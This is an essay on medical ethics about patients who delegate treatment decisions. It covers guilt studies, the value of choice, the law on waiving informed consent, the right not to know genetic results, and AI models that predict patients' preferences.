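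The two groups differed in more than who decided. Botti and colleagues point out that the American parents dealt with frequently changing medical teams, that French doctors gave less information about alternatives, and that trust in doctors may vary between countries. Their list of participants also shows that all ten French parents had a partner, while two of the American mothers were single, and that three French families had a surviving twin, compared with one American family. Any of these differences could affect how people grieve. The interviews also came early. Delphine, one of the French mothers, thought she had been brave so far but added, "Maybe it will come after, I do not know."

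The comparison is also an imperfect guide to delegation. The decisions were about a child's life, not the parents' own, and the French parents hadn't delegated anything, because the doctors never offered them the decision. Their interviews show how people may feel when someone spares them a choice, but a patient who appoints his doctor to decide may still blame himself for appointing him.

Still, guilt may not depend on how much control a person really had. American doctors often offered to withdraw treatment only when a baby was very likely to die anyway, yet the parents felt they were choosing between life and death.

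### The same decision in the laboratory

Botti and colleagues suspected that the American parents felt worse because they saw themselves as the cause of the death. To test this, they ran three experiments with a total of 468 Cornell University students. The students read about Julie, a premature baby on a ventilator after a brain haemorrhage. If treatment stopped, she would die. If it continued, she had a 40% chance of dying and a 60% chance of surviving with severe brain damage, confined to bed and unable to speak.

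The researchers randomly assigned students either to choose for Julie as her parents or to read that the doctors had chosen. The students then rated feelings such as guilt and distress from 1 to 9, where higher scores mean they felt worse.

| What the doctors did | Students who chose | Students whose doctors chose |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: explained both options; doctors who chose stopped treatment | 7.35 | 6.61 |
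| Experiment 1: stopped treatment without mentioning the alternative | (no such group) | 7.53 |
| Experiment 2: explained both options; doctors who chose continued treatment | 6.97 | 6.25 |
| Experiment 3: explained both options; doctors who chose stopped treatment | 7.42 | 6.40 |
| Experiment 3: the same, but said that stopping was the only thing left to do | 6.81 | 6.89 |

In the first and third experiments, the scores for students who made the decision themselves include only those who chose to stop treatment, so that everyone compared had faced the same outcome.

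Students felt less bad when the doctors chose, as long as the doctors had explained both options. In the first experiment, this advantage disappeared when the doctors didn't mention the alternative. A doctor who hides the options to spare someone's feelings may therefore not make that person feel any better.

The advantage also disappeared when the doctors said that nothing else could be done. Botti and colleagues think hearing this made the students who chose feel less responsible for the death. That may explain why they felt better than those who had chosen without hearing the doctors' opinion, but it doesn't explain why the students whose doctors chose felt worse, by almost as much.

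If a firm opinion does relieve the person choosing, a patient might get some relief while keeping the final say. Research by Emma Levine, Celia Gaertig and Samantha Kassirer suggests that people want expert guidance when they face difficult medical decisions, according to a press release from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. A urologist could offer the 68-year-old man such guidance before she agrees to choose for him.

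The experiments also show that people can hate making a decision without wanting someone else to make it. In the first experiment, students who had to choose rated how much they liked having to do so at 1.60 out of 9, but they rated how much they would rather the doctors had decided at only 2.74. Students whose doctors had explained both options and then decided liked their position much more, at 6.54, yet they rated how much they would rather have decided themselves at 4.76. A doctor who hears "I can't bear this" should therefore not assume that the patient wants the doctor to decide.

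The students who chose were more confident than the others that the best decision had been made, so doubt about their choice does not explain why they felt worse. Reassuring a patient that he chose well may not relieve him of the feeling that he caused what followed.

These results come from students who spent 15 minutes imagining a dying baby, and the differences were at most about one point on a nine-point scale. Botti and colleagues find it reassuring that the students reacted much as the parents had. But people often mispredict their own feelings, and the experiments can't show how long any relief would last.

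### Cancer patients' ratings of their care

A much larger study, *Association of Actual and Preferred Decision Roles With Patient-Reported Quality of Care* (Kehl, Landrum and colleagues, 2015), seems to point the other way. It surveyed 5,315 Americans with lung or colorectal cancer about 10,817 decisions on surgery, chemotherapy and radiotherapy. It used the Control Preferences Scale to ask which role patients generally preferred and which they had played in each decision. Only 6% of patients preferred the doctor to decide, but patients said the doctor had decided in 17% of decisions.

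Patients also rated the quality of each treatment they received. The table gives the percentage of treatments they rated "excellent", adjusted for age, education, health, depression, cancer stage and other characteristics.

| Role the patient preferred | Patient decided | Shared decision | Doctor decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient decides | 68.0% | 67.2% | 59.7% |
| Shared decision | 68.6% | 70.2% | 60.2% |
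| Doctor decides | 65.0% | 74.8% | 56.8% |

Even patients who wanted the doctor to decide gave lower ratings when the doctor decided than when they shared the decision, with 64% lower odds of calling the treatment excellent. This group was small, with 237 treatments chosen by the doctor and 143 chosen by patient and doctor together. Kehl and colleagues found no clear evidence that the effect of the doctor deciding depended on patients' preferences, so the especially large gap in this group may be due to chance.

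Nobody assigned these patients to their roles, so the ratings can't establish that letting the doctor decide makes people less happy with their care, regardless of the role they say they want. The ratings have several other possible explanations.

A hurried or dismissive doctor may fail to involve patients in decisions and also give them worse care in other ways. Patients would then rate their care lower when the doctor decided, even if they didn't mind who made the decision. The survey also took place three to six months after diagnosis, often after treatment had begun. Someone whose chemotherapy went badly might remember the decision as the doctor's, while someone who did well might remember making it together.

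The patients who preferred the doctor to decide may also have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. They were less likely to give their doctors the top rating for communication, even after adjustment for who had actually decided. Kehl and colleagues call this finding counterintuitive. Perhaps some of these patients had given up on being heard, which would explain both their preference and their lower ratings.

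The main problem for judging delegation is what counts as the doctor deciding. Kehl and colleagues merged the scale's last two roles, so the table would count a patient as getting the role he preferred even if he wanted the doctor to consider his opinion and the doctor decided with little or no input from him. The survey also had no question about whether patients had told the doctor to choose. Some of the 237 treatments may have followed a request like the 68-year-old man's, while in others the doctor may simply have announced a plan.

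Earlier findings are mixed on whether patients benefit from having the role they want in decisions. Kehl and colleagues cite studies of breast cancer in which women whose role matched their preference were more satisfied, and a small study of several cancers in which only the actual role made a difference. *Most cancer patients prefer shared decision making* quotes a commentary by Hawley and Jagsi, who called the results "conflicting" and wanted better measurement.

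A better test would start with patients who ask their doctor to choose. Researchers could randomly assign some to a doctor who agrees at once and others to one who first asks what matters to them and offers a recommendation. A year later, they could compare regret between the two groups. Every patient could still have the doctor choose, so no patient would have to decide.

### Paying to keep a choice, or to be rid of it

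Surveys can't easily separate people's wish to decide from their belief that they will decide better. Economists and psychologists have tried to do so by asking people to give up money for control.

*The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) reports an experiment in which 50 people repeatedly chose between two coloured shapes. In some rounds the right shape won £10, and in others the wrong one lost £10. No rule connected the shapes to the outcomes, so participants could expect to be right only half the time. They could instead pay an algorithm to choose for them, and were shown its success rate and fee before deciding. In a round with a £10 prize, an algorithm that was right 90% of the time and charged £1 would have earned a participant about £8 on average, compared with £5 from guessing.

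Participants would have done best by delegating in half the rounds, but they delegated in only 29%. They kept the choice in nearly half the rounds where delegating would have paid better, and delegated in only about 5% of those where it would have paid worse. Some overestimated their own skill. After allowing for that, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues calculated that participants would give up an average of £2.50 to keep control in a winning round and £3.53 in a losing one. Participants also estimated quite accurately how often they had delegated when they should have, which suggests they knew control was costing them money.

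Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues think this counts against the idea that people delegate unpleasant decisions to avoid regret. But participants never learned the result of any round in the delegation task, so they had little to regret. A man who chooses surgery, by contrast, will find out whether it leaves him incontinent. The participants could also delegate only to algorithms, and might have trusted a person more.

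Other experiments have found a similar attachment to control. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe one by the economists Owens, Grossman and Fackler, in which people could bet on themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Given their beliefs about who would be right, they should have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, also found that people value the right to decide for its own sake. In their task, the decision affected other people too, so participants might have enjoyed having power over them. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) tested three possible motives in France and Japan: desire for power over others, for independence from others, and for self-reliance. Only the desire for self-reliance had a significant effect.

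These averages can hide people who would rather not choose. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, looked for such people in online experiments with 1,422 participants. They gave each person a series of choices between lotteries, adjusting the prize until they found two lotteries that the person valued about equally. They then asked how much the person would pay to choose between those two, or to have a stranger choose instead. Neither lottery was better to that person, so choosing brought no better prize.

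Most participants (53.8%) would pay to choose, giving up 14% of the lottery's value on average. Another 19.1% wouldn't pay either way, and the remaining 27.1% would give up an average of 9% to have the stranger choose. When a coin toss replaced the stranger, the average amount people would pay to keep the choice fell by half, so some of them seem to have objected more to another person choosing than to losing the choice.

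The stranger's knowledge can't explain why the 27.1% delegated, because there was no better lottery to find. Some may have liked leaving things to chance, and Freundt and colleagues can't distinguish this from disliking choice itself. A person who pays to avoid choosing a lottery may also still insist on choosing an operation. But the result makes it harder to assume that everyone who declines a choice secretly wants to make it.

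### When to accept the request and when to ask again

The findings on the American parents and the students lend some support to Schneider's claim that responsibility can be a burden. Refusing to choose for a patient may leave him blaming himself for a bad result, and defenders of optional autonomy can count that as a harm of making him decide. They can't promise that asking someone else to decide would relieve him, though, because neither the French parents nor the students whose doctors chose had asked anyone to decide for them.

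Katz can use Kehl and colleagues' ratings as a reason to keep talking to a patient who says "you decide". Asking again takes only a few minutes, and it could help if the ratings are low because doctors stopped listening. After explaining her recommendation, the urologist might ask the 68-year-old man whether he still wants her to choose, and she might ask again before the operation. Kuflik could add that many students partly wanted the role they didn't have, which is a reason to let people take back a decision they have handed over.

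None of this means that a patient has a duty to decide. If people who choose are happier with their care, choosing may be wise, but a patient does no wrong by passing up some satisfaction. What people will pay for control shows what they want, and some will pay to avoid it. Wolff and the Kantians wouldn't rest their case on such results, since they think people should take responsibility even when doing so hurts them.

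The interviews with parents are more of a problem for someone who wants to leave the decision to his family. The American parents were the ones who felt guilty, and they had decided for someone they loved, as his family would. If the man of 68 asks his daughter to choose, he may only pass that guilt on to her. He should first find out whether she could live with having chosen the operation if it left him incontinent.

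## What the law lets people waive, and whether they may refuse to know

Even if the urologist is willing to choose the 68-year-old man's treatment, the law may not allow it. Judges and legislators usually let a patient excuse his doctor from explaining a treatment, but they are much less willing to let him excuse her from getting his consent.

### Giving up the explanation

*Pap Smears* (2021) recounts how Ralph Cobbs had an operation for an ulcer, then lost his spleen, developed a second ulcer and lost half his stomach. Nobody had told him about these well-known risks. He sued, and in *Cobbs v. Grant* (1972) the Supreme Court of California held that doctors owe patients "reasonable disclosure of the available choices" (quoted in *Schiff v. Prados*) and of the dangers of each. The court added that a doctor need not disclose the risks to a patient who asks not to hear them.

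The judges also distinguished operating on someone without his agreement, which is battery, from getting his agreement without explaining enough, which is negligence. A patient who declines the explanation gives up only his complaint that he wasn't told enough.

New York has a similar rule in statute. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 2805-D* (2014), a doctor accused of not explaining enough has a defence if the patient assured the doctor that he would go ahead whatever the risk, or that he didn't want the information. The first kind of patient thinks that nothing he might hear would change his mind, while the second may suspect that something would.

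The leading British case is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention it because she believed that most women who knew would ask for a caesarean, and that this would be against their interests. The baby was seriously injured. The Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would.

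But the judges also accepted that a person can decide not to hear about the risks, just as she can ignore the leaflet in a packet of medicine. A doctor need not discuss them with someone who makes it clear that she would rather not. Failing to ask about risks is not the same as declining to hear about them. Earlier English judges had put some weight on whether the patient asked questions. The Supreme Court called this "profoundly unsatisfactory", because the patients who know least are the least able to ask, and most patients feel intimidated to some degree.

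In Germany, section 630e of the Civil Code lets a doctor omit the explanation if the patient has explicitly waived it. Uniklinik Freiburg's *Provision of information before treatment measures* (2022) tells the hospital's doctors that the patient should, if possible, express the waiver to two members of staff. The doctor then records it in the patient's file, and the other staff member confirms it as a witness.

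Professional guidance in Britain is more cautious. The General Medical Council's *Decision making and consent* (2020, last updated December 2024) advises doctors that patients usually need some basic information before treatment can go ahead, including what the options are and what they aim to achieve. A patient who has picked an option but doesn't want the details should still hear whether it is invasive, how much pain to expect, how to prepare, and whether there is any risk of serious harm. If he refuses even that, the doctor has to judge whether his consent is valid.

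### Giving up the consent

None of these rules lets the urologist operate without asking the man first.

| Source | May he give up the explanation? | May he give up the consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court of California, *Cobbs* | Yes, if he asks not to hear the risks | No; operating without it is battery |
| New York State Senate, section 2805-d | Yes, if he has assured the doctor that he doesn't want it | The section doesn't cover this |
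| *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* | Yes, for the risks, if he makes his wish clear | No |
| German Civil Code, sections 630d and 630e | Yes, explicitly | No; he must consent, and can revoke his consent at any time without giving reasons |
| GMC guidance | Most of it, though he usually needs the basics | No; nobody else can decide for him |

These rules contain exceptions for emergencies and for patients who can't decide, which don't apply to the man of 68.

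In practice he can still get much of what he wants. The urologist chooses surgery and briefly tells him what it involves, and he agrees. Legally he has made the decision, although only she weighed the options. The law therefore lets him defer to her judgment but makes it hard for him to delegate the decision to her.

Relying on a general permission such as "do whichever you like" would be riskier for her. In *Chatterton v Gerson*, an English case from 1981, the judge held that consent is real once a patient knows in broad terms the nature of the intended procedure. A man who has said only "whichever you like" doesn't know whether he is about to lose his prostate or start several weeks of radiotherapy. For this reason, the appointed fiduciary that Davies and Parker propose would need a change in the law.

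In England, a person can appoint someone to make medical decisions for him, but the appointment takes effect only if he loses capacity. California's Probate Code lets a person make the appointment effective immediately and revoke it later, though he can't normally appoint the doctor in charge of his care. In California, the man of 68 could therefore hand the decision to his daughter, but normally not to his urologist.

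There is a good argument for insisting on a final yes, since it takes the patient a few seconds and gives him a chance to catch a misunderstanding before anyone operates on him. But it does little for a patient who dreads having been the one to agree. The judges in *Montgomery* considered the objection that some patients would rather trust their doctors than hear about all the risks, and answered that such patients can decline the information. That doesn't help the man of 68, who has already read the table and doesn't want to choose. The judges offered him no alternative and hoped that patients would take responsibility for their choices and live with the consequences.

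### What makes a waiver valid

Alan Meisel, an American law professor, analysed waiver as an exception to informed consent in a 1979 article, *The "Exceptions" to the Informed Consent Doctrine*. American courts already defined waiver of other rights as voluntarily and intentionally giving up a known right, and Meisel drew on that definition. The other exceptions he discussed were emergencies, incompetence and therapeutic privilege, which allows a doctor to withhold information that would seriously harm the patient.

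A waiver has to be voluntary. If a clinic offered an earlier operation to anyone who skipped the explanation, a frightened patient might skip it to get the earlier date. A waiver should also be explicit, because a patient who nods through a consultation may not be waiving anything. He may be embarrassed, or may not have realised there was more to hear.

Finally, the patient must be *aware of the right* he is giving up. He needs to know that the doctor has a duty to inform him, that the decision is his, and that he may refuse treatment. Someone who says "whatever you think best" because he believes that doctors decide these things anyway has not waived a right.

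This last condition prevents doctors from using waiver as a shortcut, since they may have to tell a patient about his right before he can give it up. But the explanation can be brief. The urologist could say, "You're free to say no to all of this, and I'd normally go through the risks with you. Do you want me to?" If the patient says he would rather not hear them, he has met Meisel's conditions without learning any statistics.

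### How much a person must know to refuse the rest

Consent is normally valid only if the patient understands what he is agreeing to. If the same applies to waiving the right to be informed, he must understand the information before he can refuse it, which leaves nothing to refuse. If it doesn't apply, he may give up something without knowing how much it matters.

The German government came close to the first option. In its notes on the bill that became section 630e, published by the Bundestag, it required a patient to express the waiver clearly and unmistakably, and to have correctly recognised the need for the treatment, its chances of success and its risks. Taken literally, this would let only people who already know the risks decline to hear them. That might suit someone having the same operation a second time, but it would exclude Reynolds Price, who never opened his medical file.

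A way out is to distinguish between knowing what kind of information one is refusing and knowing the information itself. The man of 68 could know any of these about surgery:

- It has risks.
- Some of the risks are serious and may be permanent.
- The permanent ones include incontinence and loss of erections.
- Six years after surgery, 13 men in 100 have moderate to severe incontinence.

Knowing only that an operation has risks is too little, because nearly everything has risks. The details of those risks may be what the patient wants to avoid. If he knows that he might be accepting something that would change his life, and that he might refuse if he heard more, that seems enough for him to decline the rest, provided he also knows roughly what the surgeon will do and that he can say no.

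If he wants the urologist to choose for him, though, she will probably have to reveal the third, because he will guess why she is asking about incontinence and his sex life. So a patient who refuses information also limits how well someone else can choose for him.

A general waiver shouldn't cover facts that the patient had no reason to expect. When he says "spare me the details", he probably assumes that this is an ordinary operation by a surgeon with ordinary results. If the technique is experimental, his waiver rests on a mistake, and the surgeon should correct it. The GMC similarly advises doctors that consent without basic information is more likely to be valid if the treatment is well established for the patient's condition and there is reason to think the patient wants treatment.

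The same applies to facts about the patient. In *Montgomery* the judges discussed an Australian case, *Rogers v Whitaker*, in which a woman already blind in one eye had surgery that risked blinding the other. She had asked anxiously about risks. If she had instead said that she didn't want to hear them, her surgeon should still have told her that one of them mattered more to her than to most people, and asked whether she was sure.

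German law also distinguishes between consent and refusal when people write instructions for a time when they can't decide. According to the government's notes, written consent to a treatment is effective only if a doctor has explained the treatment or the person has waived the explanation. A written refusal is effective without either, presumably because the explanation is meant to protect patients from an intrusion they haven't understood.

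### The right not to know

Besides declining to hear about a treatment, a patient may not want to know facts about himself, such as a diagnosis or a gene that will make him ill. Article 10(2) of the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 European treaty on medicine and human rights, entitles everyone to know any information collected about their health, and requires others to respect a wish not to know it. Governments may restrict both rights by law in exceptional cases, but only in the patient's interests. Some European countries, including Britain and Germany, have not joined the treaty.

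Since 2002, French law has required doctors to respect a person's wish not to know a diagnosis or prognosis, unless other people are exposed to a risk of transmission. This exception clearly fits an infection such as HIV, because a man who doesn't know he has it may infect his partner. It fits a gene less well, because a parent can transmit a gene to a child he has yet to conceive, but his brother was born with or without the gene and can't catch it from him.

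A right not to know can't work exactly like a waiver of an explanation. A doctor who has promised not to tell a patient his diagnosis may still have to arrange treatment for it, and the patient may work out a good deal from the clinic's name. Even so, a person can reasonably want a doctor not to tell him outright.

### Whether autonomy supports a right to ignorance

The American philosopher Rosamond Rhodes argued in a 1998 article, *Genetic Links, Family Ties, and Social Bonds*, that autonomy can't justify a right not to know. She understands autonomy in Kant's sense, as governing oneself by reason. If autonomy gives people a right to the relevant facts because they need them to reason well, it can't also give them a right to refuse those facts. Rhodes concludes that people can even have a duty to learn about their genes, when the knowledge bears on what they ought to do. Someone deciding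 whether to have children, for example, may need to know what he could pass on to them.

The philosopher John Harris and the lawyer Kirsty Keywood reached a similar conclusion in their 2001 article *Ignorance, Information and Autonomy*. They argue that a woman who doesn't know how long she is likely to live can't plan the rest of her life rationally. They allow that she may choose ignorance autonomously, but someone might also autonomously choose to become a slave, and in both cases the person uses her autonomy to reduce it.

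A result in decision theory gives them some support. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a rational person's choices. She can always ignore what she learns and do what she would have done anyway, and sometimes the information will show her a better option. The proof assumes that knowledge affects her only through her choices. That assumption is false for a woman who would spend 20 years dreading an illness she can do nothing about.

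Tuija Takala, a Finnish philosopher, answered Rhodes in *The Right to Genetic Ignorance Confirmed* in 1999. She understands autonomy more liberally, as people's freedom to run their own lives as long as they don't harm others. On this view, a person may refuse a genetic test if her ignorance harms nobody else, and she needn't show that the refusal is rational or that it will make her better at planning.

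Roberto Andorno, a legal scholar and bioethicist, defended the right not to know in a 2004 article, *The Right Not to Know*. He argues that unwanted knowledge of a serious genetic risk can harm people psychologically, and that each person should be able to decide whether to receive it. Critics compare the right to the old paternalism, in which doctors withheld information from patients, but Andorno replies that patients now make that choice themselves. He adds that people must claim the right explicitly, because nobody can presume what they would want, and that it can be overridden when disclosure is necessary to protect others, especially relatives, from serious harm.

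Much of this dispute is about which kind of autonomy matters. Rhodes, Harris and Keywood care about people's capacity to govern themselves, and they are right that ignorance can weaken it. Takala and Andorno care about who has authority over the choice. A choice made in ignorance is still a choice, so Rhodes, Harris and Keywood need a further argument to show that someone else may override it. Even if a woman has a duty to find out about her genes, it doesn't follow that her doctor may force the result on her, because people have many duties that nobody else may make them perform.

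The comparison with slavery is also weak. The woman can take the test next month if she changes her mind, but she can't unlearn the result once her doctor tells her. Anyone who dislikes irreversible choices, as Mill did, should be at least as worried about telling her as about letting her wait. This changes if waiting is dangerous, because a person who refuses to know about a preventable cancer may find out too late to prevent it.

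### Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease destroys brain cells, usually from middle age, and gradually takes away control of movement, mood and thought. There is no cure. A single faulty gene causes it, and each child of a parent with the gene has a 50% chance of inheriting it. Since 1993, people at risk have been able to take a reliable test years before they have symptoms.

In surveys before a predictive test for Huntington's disease was available, most people at risk said they would take one, but far fewer did. In a 2016 study, the UK Huntington's Disease Prediction Consortium counted 9,407 predictive tests in Britain up to 2014 and estimated that only 17.4% of people at 50% risk had been tested over the previous two decades.

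These people know that a test exists and what it could show, and they are declining to learn one specific fact, so the informed waiver puzzle hardly arises for them. Some may be postponing the test or may find a clinic hard to reach, and the figures don't distinguish them from people who never want to know. Even so, the figures suggest that the wish not to know is not a rare eccentricity.

Learning the result doesn't usually lead to serious harm. An international survey published in 1999 found that 44 of 4,527 people who had taken the test (about 1%) had killed themselves, tried to, or needed psychiatric hospital care. All five who died by suicide already had signs of the disease. But the people who chose the test may have been those best able to cope with the result, and most had counselling first. The same news might do more harm to someone who had refused it.

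Harris and Keywood could point out that a woman at 50% risk would plan better if she knew. She might have children sooner or forgo a long training. But she can also plan for both possibilities, as people with other uncertain futures do. Rhodes has a stronger case when the woman wants children, since each child would have a 25% chance of inheriting the gene. Even then, she can sometimes avoid passing on the gene without learning her own result. In *exclusion testing*, a clinic uses only embryos that have inherited the relevant stretch of chromosome from her healthy parent. If she doesn't carry the gene, however, the clinic will have rejected healthy embryos unnecessarily.

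A person's choice not to know is hardest to protect within a family. Suppose a man whose father had Huntington's disease has chosen not to be tested, but his adult daughter wants to be. If her mother's family has no history of the disease, her risk before testing is 25%, and a positive result would mean that he has the mutation too.

Even if he hasn't been tested, a negative result for his daughter lowers the chance that he has the gene from one in two to one in three. Among 100 fathers and daughters in this position, about 50 of the fathers have the gene, and about 25 of their daughters have inherited it. Of the roughly 75 daughters who test negative, about 25 have a father with the gene.

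The daughter may keep her result to herself, but that might be hard if the result is bad. International guidelines from 1994 advised particular care in such cases. Most of their drafters thought that if parent and child couldn't agree, the adult child's right to know should come before the parent's right not to know. This seems right. Her father's wish gives others a reason not to tell him things, but she needs the test to learn about her own body.

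### Iceland and BRCA2

By 2015, the company deCODE genetics could work out which Icelanders probably carried a harmful BRCA2 variant, which greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. It could do this by combining DNA and medical data it had collected for research from a large part of the population with the country's detailed family trees. This method could identify even some people who had never given the company any DNA. Most carriers had never refused to know about the variant, because nobody had asked them whether they wanted to know.

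About 0.8% of Icelanders carry the variant. In a population of around 330,000 at the time, that would be roughly 2,600 people, half of them female. A large international study from 2017 estimated that 69% of women with harmful BRCA2 variants get breast cancer by age 80, and 17% get ovarian cancer. At those rates, about 900 of Iceland's 1,300 female carriers would eventually get breast cancer, and about 220 would get ovarian cancer. The number with breast cancer could be much lower, since an Icelandic study from 1998 put the risk with this variant at 37% by age 70.

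Kári Stefánsson, who ran deCODE, wanted to warn the carriers. Unlike people with the Huntington's gene, they could do something about the risk, by having more frequent scans or having their breasts or ovaries removed. But the people who gave DNA for research hadn't agreed to receive results, and those whose genes deCODE had merely inferred hadn't agreed to anything. The authorities didn't allow the company to contact them.

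Andorno's requirement of an explicit choice only partly helps here. These Icelanders hadn't claimed a right not to know, so on his view that right couldn't settle the matter, but they hadn't asked to know either. Graeme Laurie, a legal scholar, would still see an interest in not knowing that deserves protection, because he bases that interest on privacy, which people have before anyone asks them what they want.

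A letter sent only to carriers would reveal that they have the variant, even if it just asked whether they wanted to know. A fair question therefore has to go to people with and without it. In 2018 deCODE opened a website where any adult could request the result, and tens of thousands of people did. This protected those who didn't want to know, although it missed people who would have wanted the warning but never heard about the website or put off using it.

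Advertising the offer better would therefore be easier to defend than staying silent or warning people who hadn't asked. The state could write to every adult, explain in general terms that a simple test might show a preventable cancer risk, and send a reminder to those who didn't reply. A woman who ignored both letters would have had a real opportunity to accept, although ignoring them isn't quite the same as refusing.

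### Findings that nobody was looking for

Doctors face a smaller version of Iceland's problem whenever they sequence a patient's genome. A test to find the cause of a man's muscle weakness could also reveal that he has a harmful BRCA2 variant. This would be an *incidental finding*, or a *secondary finding* if the laboratory had deliberately looked for it.

In March 2013, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) recommended that laboratories look for harmful variants in 56 genes whenever they sequenced a patient's genome for clinical reasons, and report any they found to the doctor who ordered the test, whatever the patient's preferences. The ACMG chose genes linked to serious conditions that doctors could prevent or treat, and expected about 1% of patients to have such a finding. A patient who didn't want to know could refuse only by declining sequencing.

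The laboratory would have to search for variants in the 56 genes, whereas a doctor who X-rays a broken rib may see a tumour without looking for one. That difference weakens an argument supporters of the policy could make, that the doctor doesn't ask whether the patient wants to hear about the tumour. It also seems unfair to make someone accept unwanted information about cancer in order to find out why his muscles are weak.

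After much criticism, the ACMG changed its position in 2014 to let patients opt out of the extra analysis when they gave their sample. If a patient opts out then, the laboratory never does the analysis, so no doctor has to keep a result secret from the patient it concerns. The patient can also decide from a general description of the list, before anyone knows whether there is bad news for him.

The ACMG has kept the opt-out and lengthened the list, which had 84 genes in its 2025 version. The list includes BRCA2 but not the Huntington's gene, because doctors can't prevent Huntington's. American guidance thus encourages people to learn about risks they can reduce, but doesn't require it.

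### A father's diagnosis and a daughter's pregnancy

In 2007 an English man killed his wife. The court found diminished responsibility and sent him to a secure hospital, where doctors suspected Huntington's disease and confirmed it in 2009. One of his daughters was pregnant, and the doctors wanted to tell her because she had a 50% risk of having inherited it. He refused to let them because he feared she might be upset, kill herself or have an abortion. She had her baby in 2010, learned about his illness a few months later when a doctor mentioned it by accident, and eventually tested positive.

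She sued, saying that she would have ended the pregnancy if she had known in time. In *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2020), the High Court held that the mental health trust treating her father had a duty to weigh her interest in knowing against his interest in confidentiality and the public interest in doctors keeping secrets. The trust owed her this duty because she had taken part in family therapy there, so its staff knew her and her risk.

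She still lost, because the judge found that the decision not to tell her was within the range of reasonable professional judgement, and that she hadn't proved she would have had the test and an abortion in time. The duty is also narrow. It came from her close relationship with the trust, and the judgment doesn't require doctors to track down every relative of every patient with a genetic disease.

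Her father was using his right to confidentiality, which is different from a right not to know his own diagnosis. But a waiver would have run into the same limit, because a patient can release his doctor from a duty owed to him but not from one owed to his daughter.

For the same reason, a relative's request doesn't normally justify withholding information from a patient. The GMC tells doctors not to withhold what a patient needs for a decision, even if someone close to him asks them to. A relative who asks this is trying to waive the patient's right, whereas in ABC's case information was withheld from a relative because of a patient's wishes.

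In France, doctors can alert a patient's relatives to a genetic risk while keeping most of his information private. If a test finds a serious genetic condition that doctors can prevent or treat, the patient must make sure that relatives at risk are informed. He can tell them himself or ask the doctor to write to them. The doctor tells them only that there is family medical information that may concern them and invites them to a genetics clinic, without naming the patient or the condition. Even a patient who has refused to hear his own diagnosis can authorise the letter.

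This would suit a BRCA2 variant better than Huntington's, because the relatives could act on what they learned. It also doesn't guarantee secrecy, since a woman who receives such a letter soon after her father has been in hospital may guess who prompted it. She also learns that she may have a genetic risk, even if she would rather not know.

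## AI predictions of a person's choices as that person's chosen proxy

If the 68-year-old man leaves his treatment to his urologist, she has only a few appointments to learn what he cares about. If he leaves it to his daughter, she may feel guilty about the result. He might prefer to leave it to a computer program that predicts what he would choose.

Bioethicists have proposed such programs for patients who cannot decide. A *surrogate*, usually a relative, normally decides for them. In many countries the surrogate should use *substituted judgement*, which means deciding as the patient would have if able. This is hard because most patients have left no instructions.

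### How the predictors would work

David Wendler, Annette Rid and colleagues proposed the *patient preference predictor* (PPP), a statistical model that infers a patient's likely choice from the choices of similar people. As Earp and colleagues explain in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), it would involve three steps:

1. Researchers survey a large, representative sample of the public. Each person gives details such as age and gender, and says which treatments they would want in various imagined medical situations.
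2. The researchers build a model of how those details relate to the choices.
3. When a patient can't decide, staff enter his details, and the model gives the probability that he would want a particular treatment.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the survey included 200 married men in their late sixties, and 140 of them said they would refuse a feeding tube after severe brain damage. A model that used only age, sex and marital status would estimate a 70% probability that such a man would refuse. A real model would combine many more details.

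Earp and colleagues proposed a *personalised predictor* (P4), a language model *fine-tuned* on text by or about the patient. Fine-tuning means further training a model that has already learned from a huge amount of general text. The patient's text could include his medical records, emails, blog posts and answers to questionnaires about his values. Developers could give his medical records more influence by repeating them more often during training. Staff would then ask the model what he would want.

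The P4 is meant to work even for people whose preferences differ from those of similar patients. Suppose 70% of men like the patient would refuse the tube, but after his brother's coma he wrote several emails saying that he would want every chance to recover. The PPP would predict that he would refuse, while a P4 trained on the emails might predict that he would accept.

### What researchers have measured

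An imperfect predictor can still be useful, because surrogates make many mistakes. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite a systematic review in which surrogates misjudged what their relatives would want in about a third of imagined cases. Earp and colleagues describe surrogates as only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best. That sounds worse than the review's overall figure, since choosing randomly between two treatments would be wrong half the time.

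Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built what they describe as the first patient preference predictor to use machine learning. It used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of older people to predict who would want resuscitation, and was right 70.6% of the time. *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences*, which uses the Swiss part of the same survey, reports that 65.2% of participants wanted resuscitation. The two samples may differ, but answering "yes" for everybody would apparently have been right nearly as often as the model.

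Only 9.3% of the Swiss respondents correctly estimated a 70-year-old's chance of surviving resuscitation outside a hospital, and those who overestimated it were more likely to want resuscitation. A model trained on their answers would therefore reproduce wishes based partly on mistaken odds. A surrogate who knew the real odds could at least ask what the patient would have wanted if he had known them too.

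*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a P4. Fifteen people in Singapore, all aged 40 or over, trained an AI agent to make resuscitation decisions for them. They told the agent which activities and goals mattered to them, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable illness to the last weeks of life. For each scenario, they made their own choice, read the agent's recommendation and reasons, and said whether they agreed.

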